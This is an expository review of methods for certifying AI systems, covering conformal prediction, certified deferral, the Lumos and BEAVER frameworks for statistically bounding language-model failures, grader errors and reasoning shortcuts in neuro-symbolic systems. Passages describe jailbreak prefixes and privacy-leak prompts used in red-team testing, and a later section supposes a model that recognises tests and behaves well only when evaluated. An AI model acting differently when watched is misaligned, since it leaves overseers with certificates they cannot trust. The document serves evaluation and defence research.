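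The guarantee holds however bad the network is, because a bad network produces longer lists. But the 90 percent is an average over cases, so, like an average failure rate, it can hide a group for which the lists are always wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that, in general, no method can guarantee 90 percent for every individual input.

If over-limit receipts are rare, the ordinary version is almost useless for the cap property, because the lists could leave out "refuse" for all of them and barely change the average. The remedy is to calibrate on over-limit receipts alone and use the resulting threshold to decide when to list "refuse". An error target of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 over-limit receipts for calibration.

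That is far fewer than the 2,995 clean receipts needed to show a failure rate below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. The conformal guarantee needs fewer because it is also an average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn. With about 1,000 calibration cases and a 10 percent target, the true coverage usually lies between 88 and 92 percent, and for almost half of samples it is below 90. An assessor who wants 95 percent confidence that the company's threshold gives at least 90 percent coverage would need to use roughly the 915th score instead of the 900th.

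*Risk control* extends the idea to other kinds of loss, such as the amount of money wrongly approved. One method, Learn then Test, uses calibration data to test whether each of a series of settings keeps the average loss below a limit. It corrects for the number of settings tested and keeps those that pass.

### Answering alone or asking a person

Certified deferral applies this kind of test to the decision whether a model should answer. The model answers alone if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. The certificate gives an upper bound on the error rate among the cases the model answers alone. The bound still applies to a group of answers, but the group excludes the cases where the model was least confident.

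The method needs a usable measure of confidence, but people who use a language model through a text interface often can't see its probabilities. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) sample several answers to the same question and measure how well the answers agree in meaning. These scores can rank answers by reliability, but turning a score into an error rate requires calibration data.

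Asking the model how confident it is takes less computation. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested this on eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and gave a confidence score with every answer. For each of the 22 model–task pairs, Shen used 200 questions to look for a confidence threshold. He computed a Clopper–Pearson bound for every candidate threshold, with α divided by the number of candidates, and picked the lowest threshold whose bound was within the risk limit.

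At a risk limit of 10 percent, no pair received a certificate. At 20 percent, three did:

- Qwen2.5-14B on ARC could answer 99.8 percent of the test questions alone and got 8.1 percent of those wrong.
- Qwen2.5-7B on ARC could answer 93.3 percent alone, with 10.8 percent wrong.
- Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA could answer 43.6 percent alone, with 14.2 percent wrong.

Part of the problem is that the models' stated confidence contains little information. Median confidence was between 80 and 100 percent for every pair, even for models that were right only a quarter of the time. Rescaling these numbers can make them match accuracy on average, but Shen proves that no order-preserving rescaling can improve the trade-off between how many questions a model answers and how many it gets wrong.

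In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct answer came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always chose the first option would have scored 100 percent and easily earned a certificate. After Shen shuffled the options, that program's score fell to 24.8 percent.

Shen also took thresholds chosen on ARC for a 20 percent risk limit and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the limit.

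| Model | Certificate on ARC at 20% | TruthfulQA questions answered alone | Error rate on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | No | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | No | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | No | 14.4% | 50.6% |

The two worst results, about 30 points over the limit, come from models that were never certified, so they aren't certificate failures. Qwen2.5-7B is more worrying for a certifier because it qualified on science questions, yet was wrong almost a third of the time on the new questions. Thresholds don't carry over, so a company that certifies its expense model on restaurant receipts needs a new calibration sample before using it on hotel bills.

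### What a refusal to certify means

Shen considers a refusal to certify useful information because it returns the decision to a person. That is the right default for deployment, but a refusal does not prove that the model exceeds the error limit. Qwen2.5-14B got no certificate at the 10 percent limit on ARC even though its error rate on the test questions was 8.1 percent. With 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answers all 200 calibration questions qualifies only if it makes at most 8 errors. At an error rate of 8.1 percent, it would make about 16 on average. It would need roughly 3,200 calibration questions for an 80 percent chance of qualifying.

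Gemma3-12B got no certificate on ARC, even at 20 percent, although it answered 89.2 percent of the test questions correctly. That was slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B, which did get a certificate.

A certifier can learn more by also computing a lower bound on the error rate from the same answers. If a model makes 30 errors in 200 questions, its error rate is above 10 percent at 95 percent confidence, and more testing is unlikely to change that. If it makes 16, the rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 12 percent. In that case, the vendor can pay for a larger sample, and people should keep checking the answers until that test is finished.

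## Certifying the behaviour of large language models

Shen's multiple-choice tests had an answer key, but there is none for most of what people want to know about a language model, such as whether it treats men and women alike or whether a persistent user can persuade it to help with a crime. A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has built a series of statistical certificates for this kind of behaviour.

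The group treats the model as a black box, sending it prompts and grading its responses, for reasons given in *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025). Verifiers that analyse the weights don't scale to models of this size, and their bounds become too loose to be useful. Vendors of the leading models keep the weights private, and there are too many architectures to write a verifier for each.

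The property is also hard to specify. No formula over the output separates a harmful paragraph from a harmless one, so a grader has to read the answer. A proof covering every prompt would often fail anyway, because attackers keep finding prompts that break well-trained models. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore ask how often a model fails on a stated distribution of prompts.

A black-box test covers the whole product, including its filters and hidden instructions, but the assessor has to trust the vendor about which model is answering. Even a record of the weights would not be enough, because identical stored weights can behave differently if the deployed system rounds intermediate results differently, as Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) point out in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*.

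### Drawing prompts from a graph

The Illinois group uses a graph to define its distribution over prompts.

1. The author of the test writes a graph. Each node holds a piece of text, such as a question or the name of a drug, and edges connect nodes that belong together.
2. A program picks nodes at random, usually by following edges, and puts their text into a template to make a prompt.
3. The model answers, and a grader decides whether the answer has the property.
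4. After a fixed number of independent rounds, the program reports a Clopper–Pearson interval for the model's success rate.

One of the group's papers, *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (2025), tests whether a model stays safe over a whole conversation. It uses a graph in which each node is a question that might draw out harmful help, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. Each conversation follows a random route through the graph, and the model passes only if every reply is safe. In a second version, the next question is further from the harmful goal if the model refuses and closer if it complies.

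The choice of graph matters a great deal. Chaudhary and colleagues give a small example in which eight edges connect seven questions about buying illegal drugs. It contains only 22 different three-question routes, so a test of 1,000 conversations would repeat each route about 45 times on average. The test would measure the model's behaviour on those routes very precisely, but it wouldn't cover any other question. The real graphs have thousands of questions.

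The same procedure works for quite different properties:

| Property | What the graph contains | One sample | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Optional extra instructions to insert into a known jailbreak | The same request about a man and about a woman, after the same random prefix | A classifier that compares the two answers |
| Reading comprehension | Drugs, diseases and the relations between them | A passage and a question such as which drug treats one disease but is unsafe with another | A program that looks for the correct option |
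| Harm in conversation | Harmful questions | A conversation of several turns | A language model that judges each reply |

A fourth paper, *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (2025), applies certification to whether agents (models that act through software tools) choose the right tool.

Chaudhary and colleagues rewrote the three tests in the table with 1,000 samples each, at 95 percent confidence. Even if a model never failed, its confidence interval would still include failure rates of up to nearly 0.4 percent, so tests of this size can expose a bad model but are too small to show that a good one meets p* = 0.001.

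### A driving test in Lumos

Each of the earlier papers described its test in its own way, which made the tests hard to compare or change. Lumos is a small programming language for writing them. The following is a simplified version of its test of whether a model that reads images knows when a car must brake in the rain:

```
repeat 200 times, then report a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval:
    obstacle = random choice of (barrier, nothing)
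    scene    = car + obstacle ahead + heavy rain
    image    = driving_simulator(scene)
    reply    = model(image, "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?")
    correct  = "yes" if obstacle is a barrier, otherwise "no"
    record whether reply matches correct
```

The grader is simple here because the program placed the barrier, which determines the right answer. The author can test another situation by changing a line or two. For right turns, the road is always clear and the question is whether a right turn is possible, so the correct answer is always "yes".

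An assessor can read a program like this more easily than a long script, but a certificate would also have to include three parts that Lumos keeps outside it: the function that supplies the probabilities for each random choice, the grader and the simulator. Lumos requires these outside programs to keep no memory between rounds and to stay the same throughout the test. If the grader is a language model, for example, it needs a fresh session for each answer, and its vendor must not update it during the test.

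Chaudhary and colleagues tested two small models that take images as input, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The table gives the 95 percent interval for the share of correct answers.

| Test | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Braking | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
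| Recognising an obstacle | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Recognising an obstacle | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

The paper's headline result is that Qwen2-VL answers safely at most 10 percent of the time in rainy right-turn scenes. The number is sound, but "safely" is misleading, because the road was clear and the model wrongly answered that the car should not turn, in one example because of poor visibility. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent on this test. A car that does not turn when the road is clear is a nuisance and may sometimes be a hazard, but the model's error was excessive caution.

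Llava's braking result in clear weather is more alarming, although the paper emphasizes it less. If half the scenes contain a barrier, a model that is right at most 30 percent of the time must miss at least 40 percent of the barriers. In one case, Llava's output described the road as clear when a barrier was directly ahead. Both models braked correctly more often in the rain, so a result in one kind of weather is weak evidence of how a model will perform in another.

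The sample size also needs checking. The paper reports 200 samples per test and a score of 83.2 percent for Qwen2-VL's right turns in clear weather, but 83.2 percent of 200 is not a whole number. The score matches 208 out of 250, and the published interval is also consistent with 250 samples. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, but a certificate should state the raw counts so that an assessor can repeat the calculation.

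### Following the likely answers one by one

Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on another. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes deterministic bounds on the probability that a model satisfies a property on a single given prompt.

BEAVER needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. The probability μ(s) of a complete answer s is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers, starting from the empty one, and repeats two steps:

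1. It picks the most probable branch that it has not yet settled.
2. If the branch is a complete answer, the grader marks it as safe or as a violation. If not, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of every possible next token, each of which becomes a new branch.

At any point, the probability P of a safe answer satisfies

$$\sum_{s \,\in\, \text{safe}} \mu(s) \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{violations}} \mu(s).$$

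The gap between the two bounds comes from the unsettled branches, which might all be safe or all be violations.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model asked for a command to list the files in a directory. Any answer that contains `rm` (which deletes files), `chmod` or `/etc/passwd` is a violation. The first run of the model gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15 and `rm` 0.12, and divides the rest among less likely openings. BEAVER follows `ls` first because it is the most probable. It stops when every unsettled branch has a probability of 0.08 or less, which takes eight runs of the model.

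| Branch | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | Safe |
| `ls` | 0.18 | Safe |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | Safe |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | Violation |
| All other branches | 0.33 | Unsettled |

The safe answers have a total probability of 0.58 and the violation has a probability of 0.09, so the probability of a safe answer lies between 0.58 and 0.91. The bounds can be tighter if the grader is allowed to judge unfinished answers. Nothing that follows `rm` or `chmod` can make the answer safe, so BEAVER could reject both immediately. That would save three runs and lower the upper bound to 0.83.

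Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, among methods that extend one branch per run, taking the most probable branch first settles everything above a given probability in the fewest runs.

They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three constraints. The model must not reveal any of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron, must not write code that a security scanner flags, and must not write text that a classifier rates as toxic. Each constraint had 300 prompts, most of them designed to provoke a violation. A prompt counts as "risky" if BEAVER proves that the probability of a safe answer is below 90 percent, and as "safe" if BEAVER proves that it is at least 90 percent. The results for toxicity were as follows:

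| Model | Average bounds on P | Gap in points | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4–90.8% | 22.4 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.6–78.6% | 22.0 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.1–31.7% | 28.6 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.4–39.4% | 39.0 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.2–23.7% | 21.5 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

These gaps are narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones but far too wide to certify a failure rate of 0.1 percent, which would require checking outputs that account for at least 99.9 percent of the probability. BEAVER is therefore much better at proving a model unsafe than at proving it safe enough.

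Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier based on sampling. That verifier is a weak baseline because it only adds up the probabilities of the different answers it has drawn, instead of calculating a Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose 70 percent of a model's answers to a prompt are toxic. The budget of 2,500 runs allows 78 answers of 32 tokens, of which about 55 would be toxic. A Clopper–Pearson bound would then put the toxic share well above half at 95 percent confidence, which is more than enough to call the prompt risky. BEAVER would still have the advantage that its result can't be due to an unlucky sample.

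The method can't test a model whose vendor hides the token probabilities, and answers in these tests were capped at 16 or 32 tokens. The bounds apply to the model's unmodified probabilities, but many products adjust these to make unlikely words rarer.

### How often Qwen-3 leaks an email address

Lumos can draw random prompts, and BEAVER can then bound the probability of a violation on each one, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from sampling the prompts.

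Chaudhary and colleagues used this combination on ten requests for Enron addresses. They put 50 random jailbreak prefixes before each request and averaged BEAVER's bounds, with a margin from the empirical Bernstein inequality. They conclude that Qwen-3 4B has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email data, and Llama-3.2 3B at least a 10 percent chance.

The 24 percent is an average over ten requests. For three of them, the model leaks with a probability of at least 79 percent, and for the other seven the test does not establish any leak. The 21 points between 79 and 100 percent are exactly the margin that the inequality adds for 50 samples that don't vary, so BEAVER must have found an almost certain leak in every sample for those three requests. The jailbreaks don't explain the split, because the average is also 24 percent without them. The 95 percent confidence level applies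 to each request separately, not to the average.

A second result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the first. When the researchers sampled one answer per prompt, 94 to 99 percent of the answers were safe for both models. They explain that sampling reflects only the model's default settings, while BEAVER considers every possible answer. That could explain rare leaks, but an address with almost all of the probability should appear in almost every sample, so three such requests out of ten should produce leaks in about 30 percent of answers. Perhaps the two tests graded the answers differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 24 percent figure deserves some caution.

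### Whose prompts the certificate covers

Wadhwa and colleagues also combined BEAVER with random prompts. They report with 95 percent confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42 percent of the prompts in their privacy test are risky. The test draws from 10,000 prompts, each pairing one of 50 requests with one of 200 versions of an instruction that tells the model it is restoring a damaged database. The versions differ in the extra commands that a program inserted at random, such as an order not to redact the address.

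Hardly any ordinary users write prompts like these, so the 42 percent doesn't estimate how often the model leaks in normal use. It also doesn't estimate how often an attacker would succeed, because an attacker would find one prompt that works and reuse it.

The true share of risky prompts can also be higher than the upper end of the interval. For privacy, the interval for Gemma-3-12B runs from 42.6 to 54.1 percent, but this is the share of prompts that BEAVER can prove risky, and undecided prompts count as not risky. An assessor who wants an upper limit has to count the prompts that BEAVER proves safe. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 142 of 300 prompts safe for Qwen3-4B, so at least about 42 percent of the prompts are safe and at most 58 percent are risky.

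A set of 10,000 prompts is small enough that there is little reason to sample. BEAVER processed 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, running 32 at a time and using one GPU for all but the largest model. At that rate, it could process all 10,000 in about 14 hours. The assessor would then have results for every prompt in the set, without needing a confidence level, and could list the worst prompts, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

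The Illinois researchers reply that the distribution is meant to be changed. With Lumos, this takes only a few lines of code, so tests can be updated for new attacks. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a company adopting a model should repeat the calculation on the prompts it expects to receive. This is convincing for ordinary users, because the company can draw prompts from its own logs, but less so for attackers, who can invent new kinds of attack.

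### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a model never fails, but the grader wrongly flags 2 percent of its answers. In a test of 3,000 prompts, the grader would report about 60 failures. The measured failure rate would then be about 0.02, so the model would miss the target of p* = 0.001 by a factor of about 20.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the model fails on 2 percent of prompts in a way the grader doesn't detect, for example by giving harmful instructions in a polite tone. The grader is again wrong on 2 percent of answers, but this time it reports no failures in 3,000 answers, and the assessor certifies a model that fails 20 times as often as p* allows.

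In general, the true failure rate can be as high as the measured rate plus the grader's error rate, if the error rate is expressed as a share of all answers. A grader that misses 2 percent of the failures changes the result very little, since it would measure a true rate of 0.1 percent as 0.098 percent.

People can correct false alarms by rereading only the 60 answers the grader flagged, but to find the failures it missed, they have to read answers it passed. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passed answers are failures, they would have to read about 3,000 of them, as many as in the original test, and find no failures. An automatic grader therefore saves little human reading at this level, unless its error rate also holds on other tests.

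Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, derive an upper bound on a judge's error rate. They start from an existing safety model, such as Llama Guard, and adjust it with very few trained numbers. The bound depends on how briefly one can write the adjustment down. A short description leaves little room to memorise the training examples, so the judge's error on those examples should be close to its error on new ones. This lets them use the same labelled examples for training and for the certificate. If the judge makes no mistakes on n examples, their bound becomes

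$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; 1 - e^{-C/n},$$

where C grows with the length of the description. For one model with 8 billion parameters, they cut the description from 576 bits to 80.

Even 80 bits is too long for a strict target. At that length and 95 percent confidence, Lamb and colleagues' formula gives a C of about 72, so a judge that made no mistakes would need about 72,000 labelled examples for a bound below 0.1 percent. Simply counting its mistakes on about 3,000 fresh examples would give the same bound. Lamb and colleagues argue that labelled safety data are scarce and hard to set aside, which is a fair reason to use their method when a bound of a few percent is enough.

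Their guarantee also requires that the judge evaluate the same kind of answers in use as in the test, so the model that writes the answers, its settings, its instructions and the distribution of prompts must stay fixed. If a judge is certified on one version of a model, the guarantee does not extend to the next version, which is usually the one that needs testing.

Chaudhary and colleagues treat improving graders as a separate research problem and let Lumos users swap in a better grader when one becomes available. Wadhwa and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks use the same graders, so if the graders are unreliable, "all benchmarking is unreliable". That is true, but people rarely treat a benchmark score as a guarantee. A certificate with p* = 0.001 is a much more precise claim, and its grader has to be accurate enough to support it.

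### Long runs by agents

An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, so a certificate for single answers gives little information about the final result. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error, a run of 500 steps has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one error. In practice the steps aren't independent, since an early mistake can cause many later ones.

Lumos avoids this problem by treating a whole conversation as one sample. The turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way, as long as the conversations are independent. The same method would work for agents, but sampling could take a long time. If each run takes four hours, 3,000 runs take 12,000 hours, or a day with 500 copies of the agent running in parallel. The grader would also have to judge everything the agent did, which is harder than judging a paragraph.

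Keeping the runs independent may be the hardest part. Each run has to start from the same state, so the copies of the agent must not share files, accounts or memory. That is possible in a simulated office, but in real use an agent starts its second task with whatever its first task left behind. A certificate based on fresh starts would not cover that second task.

BEAVER is of little use for long answers. If a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.9 at every step, then after 66 tokens even the most likely answer has a probability below 0.001, the level at which BEAVER stopped in the toxicity tests. BEAVER would leave almost all answers beyond that length undecided, unless the grader had already found a violation. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave longer answers to future work.

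### Models that recognise a test

A model could also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Suppose it fails on 5 percent of prompts in ordinary use, but recognises 99 percent of test prompts as tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in the test is then 0.05 percent, half the allowed maximum of p* = 0.001. A test with a large enough sample would very probably certify the model, although it fails 100 times as often in ordinary use as in the test.

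A model that recognises test prompts would be hard to detect, because the bound would still be valid for those prompts. Collecting more samples doesn't help, and neither does BEAVER, because the model gives harmful answers a low probability when it recognises the prompt. Prompts built from templates are probably easy to recognise, because simulated street scenes and jailbreaks assembled from stock sentences don't look much like ordinary use.

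The best defence is to replay real users' prompts word for word, with the same hidden instructions and settings. This follows from Wadhwa and colleagues' advice to test on the prompts that a company will actually serve. Because the model receives exactly the same input as it did in use, it can't tell the two apart, and its answers follow the same probabilities. The remaining risk is that future prompts differ from the recorded ones. For instance, a model could behave differently after a date too late to appear in the recorded prompts.

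Replay doesn't work as well for agents, because the world has to respond to what they do. An agent that sends an email to a made-up colleague may notice that the reply is odd, or that none arrives. Assessors can look for such suspicions in the reasoning that some models write before they answer, but the reasoning doesn't always reveal what comes next. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where the code a model drafted in its reasoning passed the security scanner. BEAVER proved the final answer risky in 22 percent of these cases for one reasoning model and 49 percent for another. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, so this isn't evidence of deception, but an assessor who had read only the reasoning would have missed the insecure code.

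## Building systems that decide by explicit rules

A language model's answer may not match its written reasoning, because nothing forces the model to follow that reasoning. In most neuro-symbolic systems, a program works out the answer from explicit rules, and a neural network supplies only some of the facts. An assessor gains more from reading the rules when they control more of the decision.

### Where the network stops and the rules start

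*A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) counts a system as neuro-symbolic only if symbols with a well-defined meaning take part directly in learning or inference. Certification depends on whether the symbols are used in learning or in inference, because rules used only in learning are not applied when the system makes a decision.

DeepProbLog and Scallop are programming languages in which a neural network turns raw input into facts with probabilities, such as "this digit is a 3, with probability 0.7". A logic program derives the answer from those facts. An assessor can read the program, the facts and the steps that lead from the facts to the answer.

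A **concept bottleneck model** uses a network to predict concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape. A simple classifier, usually a weighted sum, then picks the species from those concepts alone. An assessor can read the concept values and the weights. If the network gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct it and rerun the last step.

Developers can use logic as a training penalty. They measure how badly an output breaks the rules and add that number to the quantity that training minimises. Semantic Loss is the clearest example. After training, the network answers on its own, with no explicit rules left to inspect. Researchers often group Semantic Loss with Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version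 of Logic Tensor Networks that also consults the rules when it picks an answer, but can still break them.

**Learned programs and decision trees.** The network may be needed only for training. For example, a developer can train a network to steer a vehicle, fit a decision tree that imitates it, and install only the tree. An assessor can then trace each decision from input to action, provided the inputs are meaningful quantities such as speed or distance. A tree that branches on the brightness of single pixels is explicit but practically unreadable. Guo and colleagues cite Aegis, a system that searches for short programs made of linear formulas and inequality checks and uses them to override a controller's unsafe actions. They report 100 percent safety for it.

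### Adding two handwritten digits

MNIST-Addition, a standard test, shows how a rule engine works with uncertain facts. The system gets two images of handwritten digits and has to give the sum of the digits. The training examples are labeled only with the sum, not with the individual digits.

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 5. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. DeepProbLog multiplies the probabilities for each pair of digits, then adds up the pairs with the same sum:

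$$P(y) = \sum_{c_1 + c_2 = y} p_1(c_1)\, p_2(c_2).$$

| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.28 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.42 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.18 | 10 |

The answer is 8, with a probability of 0.54. Sums that no pair produces, such as 9, have a probability of exactly zero. The system can log the answer and the two pairs of digits that support it.

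Training uses the same formula. If the correct sum is 8, training raises the probability of both pairs that give 8, in proportion to their current probabilities. Here "3 and 5" gets 78 percent of the increase and "5 and 3" gets 22 percent. If the network had initially favoured "5 and 3", training on the correct sum would have reinforced the wrong reading.

The calculation also gets large quickly. Two digits have 100 possible combinations, but two four-digit numbers have 100 million. DeepProbLog can often rewrite the sum in a much more compact form, but in the worst case the computation still grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

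### Why a penalty gives no guarantee at run time

For one training example, Semantic Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to combinations that obey the rule. This penalty is zero if all the probability is on those combinations. Training minimises the average penalty, together with the ordinary error, over the training examples.

The average penalty can be small even when there are serious violations. Suppose a network for expense claims assigns 99 percent probability to a combination that breaks the cap on 1 in 500 over-limit receipts and obeys the cap perfectly on the others. Each violation has a penalty of 4.6, so the average is about 0.009. The failure rate is 0.2 percent, twice the limit of p* = 0.001. Even an average of zero would cover only the training receipts, and Marconato and colleagues warn that it might not carry over to new ones.

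Degrees of truth add a further problem, because two ways of writing the same rule can give different penalties. For example, "A and A" means the same as "A", but if "and" is computed by multiplication and A is true to degree 0.5, "A and A" is true only to degree 0.25.

A penalty may still make violations rarer. The assessor just has to measure how rare, by sampling, as with any other network.

### The argument for certifying readable rules

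The case for transparent design can be set out in five steps.

1. The rules compute the decision. They are not a description that somebody added later.
2. An assessor can therefore inspect them and match each rule to a requirement, as aviation engineers do with code.
3. The rules work on a limited set of symbols, so a solver can prove properties of them.
4. Each decision leaves a log of the facts and rules that produced it.
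5. A developer can correct a mistake by changing a rule, without retraining the network.

Guo and colleagues build their auditing framework on the last three. *Verification* is the ability to prove that a property holds for all possible inputs. *Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct the chain of reasoning that led to a decision, and *correction* is the ability to change the system's behaviour reliably without full retraining. They rate each family of designs on all three:

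| Design | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck models | Low | High | High |
| Logic Tensor Networks and similar | Medium | Medium | Low |
| DeepProbLog, Scallop | Medium | High | Medium |
| Symbolic solver guided by a network | High | High | Low |
| Language model with a database of linked facts | Low | High | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and in May 2026 the journal still listed the survey by Guo and colleagues as under review. Some of the ratings are hard to justify. DeepProbLog is rated higher for verification than concept bottleneck models, although both rely on a network to supply the facts. "Medium" also seems generous for methods whose rules apply mainly during training, because the first step of the argument largely fails for them.

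The only design rated high for verification is the solver guided by a network. In AlphaGeometry, for example, a language model suggests extra lines and points for a geometry problem, and a symbolic engine tries to prove the result. A bad suggestion can keep the engine from finding a proof but can't make it accept a false one. However, this works because the problem is already written in symbols, unlike a photograph of a receipt.

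The usual alternative is to explain an opaque model afterwards, with tools such as LIME and SHAP that fit a simpler model around a single decision. For the expense network, such a tool might show that the printed total influenced the decision most. But it could give the same explanation whether the network read "1 200" correctly or as 200. A rule-based system would log the misread total, so a clerk could spot the error.

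A decision tree fitted to a neural network explains the network's decisions only approximately, but it becomes an exact account of every decision if the developer deploys it in place of the network.

There is less evidence that people understand these accounts. Guo and colleagues report that clinicians' trust rose from about 67 to 94 percent when neuro-symbolic explanations replaced neural ones. They attribute this finding to several studies but cite only one, and more trust is an improvement only if the explanations are right. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic explanation methods, found few studies with human subjects. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), a survey of 191 studies, also urges caution and suggests that non-experts may need a simpler version of what the system produces.

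### When "red light" means "pedestrian"

The argument assumes that each symbol stands for what its name describes. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies a common way this assumption fails, called a *reasoning shortcut*. The system follows its rules and gets the right answers, but its symbols stand for the wrong things.

The main example is a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. The developer trains it on street images labelled only "stop" or "go", because labelling every pedestrian and traffic light would cost more. A system that reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian still stops at the right times, so it gets a perfect score and training does not correct the error.

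There are many such shortcuts. Suppose the system can face four situations: a clear road, a pedestrian, a red light, or a pedestrian and a red light together. It has to report a clear road as "neither", or it would stop when it should go. It can report each of the other three as "pedestrian", "red light" or "both", since all of these mean stop. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of using the two symbols that always lead to the right decision, but only one identifies every situation correctly. Adding more images labelled "stop" or "go" doesn't rule out the other 26, even if the images cover every situation.

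A shortcut doesn't make the decisions worse as long as the rules stay the same. Marconato and colleagues stress that a system with a shortcut can be as accurate as one without and still comply with its rules. A statistical bound on wrong stop-or-go decisions would therefore remain valid. But the shortcut undermines the benefits of being able to read the rules. The log records a red light on a street that has none, and a proof about the symbol "pedestrian" may have little bearing on actual pedestrians.

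Changing the rules can make a system more dangerous. Suppose a developer adapts the car's system for an ambulance and adds a rule that it may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. During an emergency, the system mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, outputs "red light, no pedestrian" and drives on. The new rule is sensible and needed no retraining, but it makes this mistake deadly. The mistake was harmless when the car stopped for both red lights and pedestrians.

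In 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested methods including DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on four data sets and found shortcuts even when the data were plentiful and unbiased. Systems that had learned addition through a shortcut failed on digits outside the training sums and on multiplication. In a 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues list many cases from research benchmarks but say it is difficult to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

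### Removing shortcuts and paying for labels

Sometimes a few well-chosen examples are enough. Suppose the training set for digit addition has only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the network reads each image separately. One wrong reading that fits takes 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit in total. Extra information quickly reduces that number:

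| What the training labels give | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums, the products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product, so Marconato and colleagues are not quite right that the sums and products together leave only the intended reading.

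A developer can look for shortcuts before training. The tool countrss estimates how many a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead checks whether exactly one meaning of the symbols fits the rules. It traces shortcuts to symmetries. If a rule treats two symbols alike, as the stop rule does, the system can swap them. Both approaches need a list of the concepts and rules, which a rule-based design already has.

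If the task does allow shortcuts, the developer has several remedies to choose from:

| Remedy | Extra labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts in the training data | In the worst case, every combination of concepts | 20 yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations |
| Compare inputs with a few labelled examples of each concept | At least one per concept | Works only if the concepts form separate clusters |
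| Train on a second task that uses the same concepts | Answers for the second task | Some second tasks leave shortcuts in place |
| Add a rule, such as "a light is never red and green at once" | None | Needs an expert, and some tasks have no rule to add |
| Make the system redraw the input from its concepts | None | Prevents merged concepts but not swapped ones |
| Process each object separately | None | Something has to find the objects first |

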